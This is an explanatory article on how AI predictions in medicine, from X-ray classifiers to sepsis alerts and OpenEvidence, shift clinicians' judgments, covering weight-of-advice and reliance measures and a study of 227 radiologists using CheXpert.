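# How AI predictions change clinicians' judgments of patients, and when the change helps or harms

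## How AI predictions reach clinicians

An AI prediction in medicine is a diagnosis, probability, risk category or recommended action that a computer system produces for one patient. In most uses, a clinician (such as a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant) reads the prediction, considers it with everything else they know about the patient, and decides what to do. Clinicians' judgments tend to move toward a prediction whether or not it is correct, so these systems do much of their good or harm by influencing what clinicians decide.

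### Three forms of prediction

An image classifier assigns labels to images. Developers train one on many thousands of X-rays that radiologists have labelled. It then scores a new X-ray for each finding it was trained to detect. If a score passes a threshold, the software draws a box or a coloured patch on the image. A doctor viewing an X-ray of a painful hip might see a box over a thin line in the neck of the thigh bone that could be a fracture. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, including research in which doctors in training detected hip fractures better with this kind of help.

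Software calculates a risk score from data in the patient's health record. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it might use heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results, update the probability as new values arrive, and raise an alert when the probability crosses a threshold chosen by the hospital. Strong and colleagues describe one sepsis system that put its alerts into the electronic record, where the evaluators tracked how often an alert led to action. Clinicians don't have to request these predictions, which appear while they are doing something else.

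A language model produces text. The most widely used clinical example in the United States is OpenEvidence, which is free for health professionals who register. It dates from 2023, according to Philip and Kurian's *OpenEvidence* (2026). A doctor types in the details of a case, asks what could explain them or which drug to start, and gets an answer with references to the medical literature.

These forms differ in how easily a doctor can check them. If the AI draws a box around a suspected fracture, she can look at that spot and see whether the bone is broken. A sepsis probability of 0.8 condenses many values into one number, so to check it she has to go back to the chart and form her own view. A language model's answer includes reasons and references that she can check, but doing so is slow, and a false answer can look entirely credible.

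AI predictions also differ in how strongly they recommend action. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for sale, addressed this difference in an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The agency proposes to treat a bare risk score differently from a strongly worded recommendation, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

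Strong and colleagues group the arrangements into three, based on where in the work the prediction appears. The system may assist a clinician or give a second reading, it may sort the queue and select which cases go to a person, or it may draft something that a clinician has to check and sign.

### How common this is

Image classifiers and risk scores reach clinicians mostly because hospitals buy and install them. Many need FDA authorization first, and the agency keeps a public list of authorized AI devices. In *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the list as of September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Of these, 1,230 are for radiology and 154 are for cardiology, the second-largest group. According to Mesko, none of the listed devices uses generative AI or a large language model.

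That total is a poor measure of how much AI clinicians use. An authorized device can go unused, and the total can also leave out AI that is in use. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page says the list is not comprehensive, because the agency finds entries mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related words. Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) explains that some software that helps clinicians decide may not count as a device under guidance the FDA issued in January 2026.

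Doctors often start using language models without going through the hospital's IT department, as Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) illustrates with OpenEvidence. Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues published the best figures on this in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. They analysed 271 million queries that 952,008 US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Over that period, according to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, the number of clinicians active in a given month rose from 355 to 703,265, and the average active user went from 18 queries a month to 39.5. By 2026, about 90% of one month's users came back the next.

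Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the research. The JAMA Network also has a multi-year content deal with the company, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. These ties matter less for a count of logged queries than they would for a claim that the answers were good. The researchers made no such claim. They measured use and had no data on whether the answers were right or changed anyone's care.

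Many of the 271 million queries are about a drug, a guideline or a trial rather than a prediction about a patient. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decision making and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis, though even 13.9% would be nearly 40 million questions. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of physicians' questions, depending on specialty, fell outside their own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. This may be more worrying, because a surgeon who asks about a kidney drug, for example, is poorly placed to notice a wrong answer.

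### One patient, and the basic terms

Suppose a man comes to hospital with acute breathing failure, which means his lungs can no longer keep his blood supplied with oxygen. The cause could be pneumonia, heart failure or a flare of chronic lung disease, and the treatments differ. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, for example, and heart failure with drugs that clear excess fluid. His doctor examines him, looks at his chest X-ray and, before she sees the AI system's output, puts the probability of pneumonia at 20%.

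Researchers score a judgment like hers against a *reference standard*, the answer they treat as correct. For a breast lump, this is usually a biopsy result. Pneumonia often has no definitive test, so researchers might ask several experienced doctors to read the man's whole record after he has left hospital and agree on what he had. The panel can be wrong, and a correct judgment that disagrees with it is then scored as an error.

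*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on diagnostic reasoning, cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes. The trial tested a system that detects retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina, without a specialist reading the images afterwards. Its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it flagged, was 87.2%, so it missed about 13 in every 100 of them. Its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it cleared, was 90.7%, so it raised a false alarm for about 9 in every 100 of them.

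The chance that a flagged person is ill can be much lower than either figure. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened had retinopathy, the system would flag 87 of them and about 84 of the other 900, so nearly half of its flags would be false.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If the man's doctor is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom she gives a 20% chance of pneumonia turn out to have it. The same test applies to an AI system that outputs probabilities. A system can rank patients well by risk and still be poorly calibrated. If all of a well-calibrated system's probabilities were halved, the patients would stay in the same order, but a true risk of 40% would be shown as 20%.

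The remaining terms describe what happens between the output and the person.

*Automation bias* means accepting an automated output without checking it enough, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on a wrong output. For example, the software marks pneumonia on a patient's X-ray and the doctor orders antibiotics, when a second look would have shown her fluid from heart failure. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the software did not flag it. A radiologist might overlook a tumour on a mammogram that the software left unmarked, though she would have caught it on an ordinary careful reading.

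*Anchoring* is the pull of a previously seen number or opinion on a later estimate, even when it carries no information. If the doctor glanced at "70%" on another patient's chart and then put this man at 30% instead of 20%, that would be pure anchoring. A prediction from a decent AI system does carry information and should change her estimate somewhat, so a shift toward the prediction doesn't prove anchoring. To tell whether she anchored, one has to know how large a shift the evidence justified.

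*Overreliance* is following a wrong prediction when the clinician's own judgment was, or would have been, right. *Underreliance* is rejecting a right prediction and keeping a wrong judgment. If the system gives the man a high probability of pneumonia but he has heart failure, his doctor overrelies if she drops her correct view and treats him for pneumonia. If he does have pneumonia, she underrelies if she keeps her estimate at 20% and withholds antibiotics.

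Overreliance overlaps with automation bias, but it is judged by how the case came out rather than by how well the clinician checked. A doctor can check conscientiously, find the system's evidence persuasive, and still make a mistake by following it. If she follows a well-calibrated system whenever it gives a diagnosis a 90% chance, she will be wrong about one time in ten, even if her reasoning is sound. Researchers can sort cases into overreliance and underreliance only afterwards, using the reference standard, which she does not have when she decides.

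### Why a system's accuracy is not the clinician's accuracy

Doctors who have access to an accurate AI system can be much less accurate than the system itself. Sánchez cites a randomized trial in which physicians worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, and some without. The model alone scored 92%, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. The difference between the two groups of physicians was small enough to be chance (P = .60). GPT-4 is old by now, and a newer model might well change the scores.

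A hypothetical example helps explain the gap. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, a doctor alone diagnoses 75 correctly and an AI system alone diagnoses 90 correctly. The system is right in 20 of the 25 cases she gets wrong, and wrong in 5 of the 75 she gets right. Both are wrong in the remaining 5 cases she gets wrong, and we assume those stay wrong when she uses the system. Her accuracy with the system then depends on the 25 cases in which exactly one of them is right.

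| What the doctor does in those 25 cases | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 75 |
| Always takes the system's answer | 90 |
| Takes the system's answer half the time, at random | 82 or 83 |
| Takes it only when it is right | 95 |
| Takes it only when it is wrong | 70 |

The system is 90% accurate in every row, but the doctor follows different predictions in each, and testing the system alone can't show which ones she will follow. The table is also slightly optimistic because it keeps her own accuracy fixed at 75%. A doctor who has already seen the output may look less carefully at the parts of the image that the software left unmarked, in which case her unaided accuracy no longer describes what she contributes.

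The system's accuracy can also drop at a new hospital, where patients and record-keeping differ from those in the cases its developers used to measure it. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in clinical use that reached an area under the curve of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

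The tests used to evaluate language models also often don't match how clinicians use them. In a comparison reported in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, OpenEvidence answered 89.6% of 500 licensing-exam-style questions correctly. Physicians ask it about treatment more than twice as often as about diagnosis, but *OpenEvidence* (2026), from the medical-AI blog Iamedicale, notes that most published evaluations cover diagnosis and exam questions. Little is known about how reliable such tools are for choosing a treatment or a dose.

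US regulation does little to close this gap. Of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list, 1,553 were cleared through the 510(k) route. Mesko explains that under this route a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but doesn't need to run a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared by early December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Three of the devices had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

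Researchers have done somewhat better than regulators. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 86 compared people working alone with people working with AI. Of the 67 comparisons that dealt with diagnosis, 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. Those 36 are the most useful because the three figures together show whether the AI helped and how much of its accuracy people failed to use.

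## How the shift in a judgment is measured

Comparing clinicians' accuracy with and without an AI system shows whether its predictions helped overall, but not how much they changed any clinician's judgment. To measure that change, researchers need to find out what a clinician thought before she saw the prediction, most simply by asking her.

### First estimate, advice, final estimate

To study how people use advice, psychologists run an experiment called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", estimates a quantity and then sees an estimate from an advisor, which can be a person or software. The judge then gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first. The quantity can be almost anything. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, for example, mentions a study that asked people when the Suez Canal opened. When the judges are clinicians,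 the quantity is usually a probability.

From these three numbers researchers calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The doctor of the man with acute breathing failure put his probability of pneumonia at 20%. If the AI system then shows her 70% and she settles on 40%, her weight of advice is (40 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 20/50 = 0.4, so she has moved 40% of the way to the system's figure. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

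Dividing by the gap puts large and small disagreements on one scale but hides their size. If the AI predicts 70%, a doctor who moves from 60% to 64% also has a weight of 0.4, though a 4-point shift is much less likely to change the treatment than a 20-point one.

People usually move less than halfway toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The average weight of advice was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested the advice would be poor, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested the advice would be good.

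Whether such weights are too low depends on the adviser. If judge and adviser come from the same pool of people, it is best to average their estimates, which means a weight of 0.5. A much more accurate adviser should get a higher weight. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, showed 157 British general practitioners (GPs) the output of a validated cancer-risk calculator and found a mean weight of 0.54, which is high for this literature. The researchers still thought it was too low, because they believed the best weight for that calculator was close to 1.

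The weight also doesn't depend on which diagnosis is correct. The doctor's move from 20% to 40% made her estimate better if the man has pneumonia and worse if he has heart failure, but her weight is 0.4 either way.

### What capping and dropping remove

The weight can fall below 0 or above 1. If the doctor had gone from 20% to 85% after seeing 70%, her weight would be 65/50 = 1.3. Most researchers would record it as 1, which erases the difference between adopting a prediction and going beyond it. A doctor may be right to end up above both her first estimate and the prediction if she has evidence for pneumonia that the system didn't have. If the doctor in the example had instead dropped to 10%, her weight would be −0.2. Many researchers record negative weights as 0, and so treat a doctor who moved away from the prediction like one who ignored it.

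Weight of advice can't be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula divides by zero, so researchers drop the case. But a prediction that matches the doctor's estimate can still affect her. If she and the system both estimate 70%, she might go up to 85%, or feel sure enough to cancel a further test. In a study by Pálfi and colleagues, GPs gave a range around each estimate, and these ranges narrowed more when the calculator's figure was close to their own. The prediction therefore had an effect where weight of advice works worst, and that effect could be harmful if doctor and system agree on a wrong answer.

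The measure is also unreliable when a doctor's first estimate is close to the advice. A doctor who starts at 68%, sees 70% and ends at 71% has moved one point past the advice, and after capping she counts as having adopted it completely. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) gives one summary that leaves out answers where the gap between the first estimate and the advice is less than five units. It also fits a single weight to all the answers by least squares, which counts each answer in proportion to the square of its gap, so a 50-point gap counts 625 times as much as a 2-point gap.

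How much all this matters varies from study to study. Pálfi and colleagues collected 3,140 responses, reset 3% of the weights to 0 or 1, and dropped 7% because the GP's estimate already matched the calculator's. These changes are unlikely to have affected the average weight much. The average itself, 0.54, was more misleading, because GPs moved about halfway to the calculator's figure (a weight between 0.4 and 0.6) in only 12% of responses. They didn't move at all in 29% and adopted the calculator's figure in 27%.

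### The same advice from an algorithm or a colleague

*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) used the judge-advisor design to test whether clinicians treat an algorithm's advice differently from a colleague's. The trial enrolled 323 clinicians, mainly through British hospices, and analysed responses from 283 of them: 138 doctors, 116 nurses and 29 others, such as physiotherapists and healthcare assistants. Each clinician read summaries of five real patients with advanced cancer. For each patient, they estimated the probability of survival for two more weeks, saw another estimate, and then gave a final one.

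The advice always came from PiPS-B14, a prognostic model for such patients. It was 50% for one patient, 75% for two and 90% for two. The researchers varied only the stated source, randomly assigning 141 participants to be told that the advice came from the algorithm and 142 to be told that it came from another clinician. Doctors were told that this clinician was a nurse, and everyone else was told that it was a doctor.

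| Mean weight of advice | Labelled as an algorithm | Labelled as a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Advice of 50% | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Advice of 75% | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Advice of 90% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Doctors | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Nurses | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Other professions | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Up to 5 years in palliative care | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 6 to 14 years | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 15 years or more | 0.44 | 0.27 |

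In the statistical model, the overall difference in weight between the labels was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.18). For a clinician whose first estimate was 20 points from the advice, that is an extra shift of about 2.4 points. Bruun and colleagues note that nobody has established how large a difference in weight must be to matter clinically.

Some of the extra weight participants gave the algorithm could be a response to its reported accuracy rather than to the label. The algorithm group also read that the model had been as accurate as a doctor or a nurse in an earlier study, while the other group was told only that a clinician had made the estimate. However, Pálfi and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of their GPs an account of how the calculator was built and how accurate it was, and this made no detectable difference to how far the GPs shifted their judgments.

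Clinicians gave less weight to advice of 75% than to advice of 50% or 90%, and Bruun and colleagues have no explanation for this. There were only one or two patients at each level, so the difference may be due more to those patients than to the percentages.

The results on experience are less clear than Bruun and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it didn't affect how clinicians used advice. Total years of work made almost no difference, but clinicians with up to five years in palliative care gave advice a weight of 0.43 across both groups, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for the more experienced, and the confidence intervals for these differences exclude zero. The trial did not detect any variation by experience or profession in the extra weight given to the algorithm, but with 29 people in the "other" professions, it could easily have missed some.

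The article's methods section at one point describes the advice as the probability of *death*, though participants estimated survival. The results fit survival, since the advice averaged 76% and the mean estimate rose toward it, from 65% to 69%. The printed formula also takes the absolute value of the denominator but not the numerator, which would give a negative weight to anyone who lowered their estimate toward the advice. This is probably a misprint, since the article gives the range of weights as 0 to 1.

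### When the answer is yes or no

A radiologist deciding whether a hip is broken can only keep her answer or switch, so she can't move 40% of the way to a prediction. Researchers could count how often she switches when the AI disagrees with her, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction. But a doctor who switches only when the AI is right could have the same switch fraction as one who often switches when it is wrong.

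Researchers sort the cases by whether the doctor's first answer was right and whether the AI was right. In an invented example, two groups of doctors read the same 100 X-rays, give the same first answers, and use the same AI.

| First answer | AI's answer | Cases | Group A right at the end | Group B right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 18 | 12 |
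| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 | 81 |

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the doctor switched to the right answer, counting only the 20 cases in which she was first wrong and the AI was right. It is 18/20 = 0.9 for Group A and 12/20 = 0.6 for Group B. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases in which she kept her right answer, counting only the 10 cases in which she was first right and the AI was wrong. It is 3/10 = 0.3 for Group A and 9/10 = 0.9 for Group B. Schemmer and colleagues defined both measures in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions.

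Both groups finish with 81 correct answers, and both are right in 21 of the 30 cases where doctor and AI disagreed. Group A switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in seven cases, and Group B did so in only one. However, Group B kept eight of its own wrong diagnoses when the AI was right. If the AI's mistakes are mostly missed fractures, Group A will send home more patients with a broken hip that a doctor had already spotted.

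*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measures how well people tell good advice from bad with one number, the rate at which they follow correct advice divided by the rate at which they follow incorrect advice. Someone who follows advice at random scores 1. Group A scores 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and Group B scores 0.6/0.1, or 6. But Group B switched to incorrect advice only once, and a second such switch would have halved its score to 3.

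Real studies have the same problem, because when the doctors and the system are both good, there are few cases where the doctor is right and the system is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), only 48 of the 736 decisions collected from 46 physicians were of this kind, so the RSR of about 65% has a wide confidence interval, from 51% to 78%.

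A deeper objection to scoring reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right is that it can make a doctor's best available policy look like a mistake. In the invented example, the AI was right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. A doctor who couldn't tell which 20 would do best, on average, to follow it every time. She would finish with 80 correct answers and an RAIR of 1, but her RSR would be 0, which looks like blind deference.

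*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two sources of loss. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which online participants answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this caused very little loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust the AI less would not have fixed.

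RAIR and RSR are not yet standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, found that 10 studies used RAIR, 9 used RSR, and 13 reported a rate of overreliance. That rate can be inflated, because a traditional definition described in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) counts every wrong answer that matches wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had given the same answer before seeing the advice. By that definition, all 10 of the cases above in which doctor and AI were both wrong would be overreliance, even though the AI didn't change the doctor's answer.

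### What a first answer reveals, and what it changes

All of these measures require the clinician's judgment from before they saw the prediction. Many trials don't collect it, and instead randomize clinicians to see the prediction or not and compare the two groups' final judgments.

Such a trial would show that the doctors in the invented example were right in 70 cases without the AI and 81 with it, whichever group it tested. In the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, doctors without it would be right 10 times, Group A 3 times and Group B 9 times. A randomized trial can therefore detect the damage in Group A if it reports results separately for right and wrong predictions. Even then, it measures only the net change. If some doctors abandon correct answers while others correct their own mistakes, the two partly cancel out, and the trial's results can't show which doctors did which.

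Unlike a comparison of answers given before and after the AI appears, randomization can show whether the AI changes how a doctor first looks at the image. Some of the shift between a first and a final answer may also come from looking at the case again rather than from the advice. A control group that gets a second look without a prediction would show how much. Bruun and colleagues had no such group, so their weights of 0.44 and 0.31 may include some of this effect. The difference between the weights is more reliable, since both groups looked twice.

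The bigger worry is that writing down an answer before seeing the AI's makes people stick to it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output at once. The other eight had to record provisional answers first, and they later changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output at once marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

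Since the committed group revised so little, its final answers are close to what radiologists would say with no AI. Most of the six-point difference is therefore probably the effect of showing the flag from the start. The before-and-after comparison would have largely missed this effect.

Fogliato and colleagues also measured the flag's influence in a way that requires neither a first answer nor a group without AI. The flag appeared only when the AI's confidence reached 60%, so findings at 59% and 61% should be nearly alike apart from the flag. Among radiologists who saw the output at once, the chance of marking a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at that threshold. It also jumped by 11 points in the committed group, so some of the jump probably reflects the X-rays themselves. The 13-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the extra influence.

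This experiment was small and used a looser significance threshold than usual (0.1 instead of 0.05). One earlier experiment with lay people found that committing to a judgment first reduced reliance on wrong advice, but another found no difference. Pálfi and colleagues also expected that asking for a first estimate would reduce the calculator's influence, though they didn't test this. They said it could also increase that influence, because GPs who know that someone can compare their estimate with the calculator's may move toward the calculator's to avoid looking wrong.

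Weights from judge-advisor experiments are more likely to understate than overstate the influence of software that shows its prediction from the start, as much hospital software does. The size of any understatement is unknown for doctors estimating probabilities, because the best test so far used vets making yes-or-no judgments.

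## How clinicians combine a prediction with their own evidence

A doctor who raises her estimate of a patient's risk from 20% to 40% after seeing an AI prediction may have raised it too little, too much or by about the right amount. Which is true depends on how much the prediction added to what she already knew.

### How far an estimate should move

Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising an estimate when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

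new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if he doesn't.

Suppose the AI system had flagged pneumonia in the man with acute breathing failure instead of giving a percentage. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, it flags 80 of every 100 patients who have pneumonia and 10 of every 100 who don't. A flag is eight times as likely if he has pneumonia as if he doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 8. His doctor's first estimate of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 8 gives odds of 2, or a probability of 67%.

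Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients like him, 200 have pneumonia, and the system flags 160 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 who don't have it. So 160 of the 240 flagged patients, or 67%, have pneumonia. If the system doesn't flag him, her estimate should fall to about 5%.

This calculation assumes the flag is independent of the evidence behind her 20% estimate, and often it isn't. Suppose she has already accounted for a faint shadow on the X-ray, and the system's flag is based on the same shadow. Fluid from heart failure can look similar, so the system will also flag many patients who have such a shadow but no pneumonia. If, among patients with a shadow like this one, it flags 90% of those with pneumonia and 30% of those without, the flag's added likelihood ratio is only 3. Her odds then go from 0.25 to 0.75, and her estimate should be 43%.

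If she settles on 40%, she has moved far too little in the first case and about the right amount in the second. Her weight of advice is the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on why she started at 20%.

She will rarely know which case she is in. A doctor may be able to look up a system's sensitivity and specificity, but nobody is likely to have measured how often it flags patients with this particular shadow, so she has to guess how much of the flag reflects evidence she has already seen.

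### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied how professional radiologists deal with this problem. Of their 227 participants, 194 came through teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 worked for VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare system. They read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. They estimated the probability of each possible finding and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

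In the experiment, radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI prediction, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions came from CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. CheXpert uses only the image, so radiologists who saw the history had information that the AI lacked.

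Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice. The 33 at VinMec read each of their patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to help them forget the AI's predictions. The other 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers compare the same radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the prediction. The gap at VinMec also reduces the risk, discussed in the previous section, that radiologists stick to an answer they have just written down.

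Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital set the reference standard by judging every case from the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other standards, including one that kept only the clear-cut cases, and got similar results.

The AI model CheXpert had an area under the curve of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of its predictions with radiologists' unaided estimates reached 0.88, so those estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. When radiologists saw the predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%. But their average error, the distance between their stated probability and the reference standard, did not improve significantly. Seeing the clinical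 history did reduce this error, by 4.0%. Radiologists were about 4% slower with the AI.

The average effect combines gains in some cases with losses in others. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, seeing that prediction made radiologists clearly more accurate. When the probability was roughly 20% to 60%, seeing it made their estimates less accurate and their decisions wrong more often. Accuracy seemed to improve again between 60% and 80%, but there were too few cases to be sure, and even fewer above 80%.

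The effect also varied with the radiologist's own confidence. The AI helped when her unaided estimate was uncertain and harmed her when she had been confident that the finding was absent. Some of this pattern might appear without any AI. Estimates vary between readings, so a very low estimate will tend to be a little higher the second time. Because very low estimates are usually right, that increase looks like harm. The comparison by the AI's confidence avoids this problem because CheXpert gives an X-ray the same probability whether or not the radiologist sees that probability.

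### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

An ideal reasoner can always disregard a useless prediction, so on average extra information should never make her worse. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule that allows for mistakes:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the prediction) + d × log(odds from her own evidence)

For someone who reasons perfectly, b (the weight on the AI's prediction) and d (the weight on her own evidence) are both 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for any overlap between the two. In the model that fitted the radiologists best, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87, so they gave their own evidence nearly full weight but the AI's prediction only about a quarter of the weight that perfect reasoning would give it. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect."

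If we leave out the model's constant term, a doctor with these weights in the pneumonia example would treat a likelihood ratio of 8 as if it were about 1.7. Her final estimate of the probability of pneumonia would be 34%, well below 67% and also below the 43% that is correct when her judgment and the system's prediction are based on the same shadow.

Giving a prediction too little weight can't explain the harm by itself. A doctor who makes only this mistake adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but not far enough. Any decision she changes because of the prediction therefore changes to the one a perfect reasoner would make. She benefits less from the AI than she could, but having it doesn't make her decisions worse.

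The second mistake can make her worse off. In the best-fitting model, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees what looks like a patch in the lung and puts the probability of airspace opacity at 60%. The AI then gives 30%. If only 10% of the X-rays she reads have this finding, 30% from a well-calibrated system is three times the usual rate. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, it supports the finding, and giving it full weight would raise her estimate to about 85%. But the AI has analysed the same patch. If it normally gives a much higher probability when such a patch is real, then 30% is a reason for her to lower her estimate.

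The radiologists behaved much as in this example. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, their estimates rose on average, but under the model of a perfect reasoner, they should have fallen.

Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by comparing the apparent strength of the AI's evidence on its own with its strength after accounting for the radiologist's unaided estimate.

| The AI's evidence after allowing for the radiologist's own | Share of readings | Change in average error when she saw the prediction |
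|---|---|---|
| Same direction, at least as strong as it looked | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Same direction, weaker than it looked | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Opposite direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

The average error across the whole experiment was 0.22, so a drop of 0.111 is large. The gain in the first row and the losses in the other two cancel almost exactly when each row is weighted by its share, which is how an accurate AI could change radiologists' estimates without improving them on average.

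The two-mistake explanation is less certain than the results it explains. The researchers registered their main comparisons in advance but not this model, and the sorting in the table relies on unaided estimates, with the weakness described above. People may also reason quite differently. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 US residents estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, then saw an AI's verdict that the person was "more likely" over or under 21. Participants changed their estimates most when the verdict contradicted a near-certain estimate, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. The formula above instead implies that near-certain estimates should barely move in percentage points. Two other models fitted better, including one in which people move part of the way to the nearest belief that agrees with the verdict.

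Those participants were lay people reading a verdict in words, while the radiologists saw probabilities and had studied 50 example cases beforehand, so the formula may still describe radiologists well. Even if it doesn't, the finding that uncertain predictions cause harm still holds, because it comes from comparing readings with and without the AI and doesn't depend on any theory of how people reason.

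### Why they would divide the cases

Agarwal and colleagues compared three ways to handle a case at each level of AI confidence: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did better without its prediction than with it. Radiologists who saw the prediction were rarely the best choice in either situation, and they took as long as those who didn't see it.

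How many cases should go to the AI and how many to radiologists depends on the cost of a missed finding. The researchers set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 a case and estimated from the participants' recommendations that a false alarm is about half as bad as a miss. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take more of the cases, up to half, and decide most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The division with the fewest errors would be more accurate than an unassisted radiologist and save about $5 of radiologist time per case.

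The answer would be very different if radiologists combined the evidence perfectly. If each missed finding cost $10,000, the AI alone would then decide only 21% of cases, and a radiologist would use its prediction in all the others. The case for dividing the work therefore depends on how these radiologists used the predictions, and training that corrected their mistakes would weaken it. They had a short introduction to CheXpert but not months of experience with it. Agarwal and colleagues do not establish whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong idea of what the AI could do.

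The researchers calculated this division of cases but didn't test it with radiologists. It deals with one finding at a time, but an X-ray can show several. If the AI's prediction is confident for the heart but uncertain for the lungs, someone still has to open the image. Radiologists may also read cases differently if they know they only get the ones with uncertain AI predictions.

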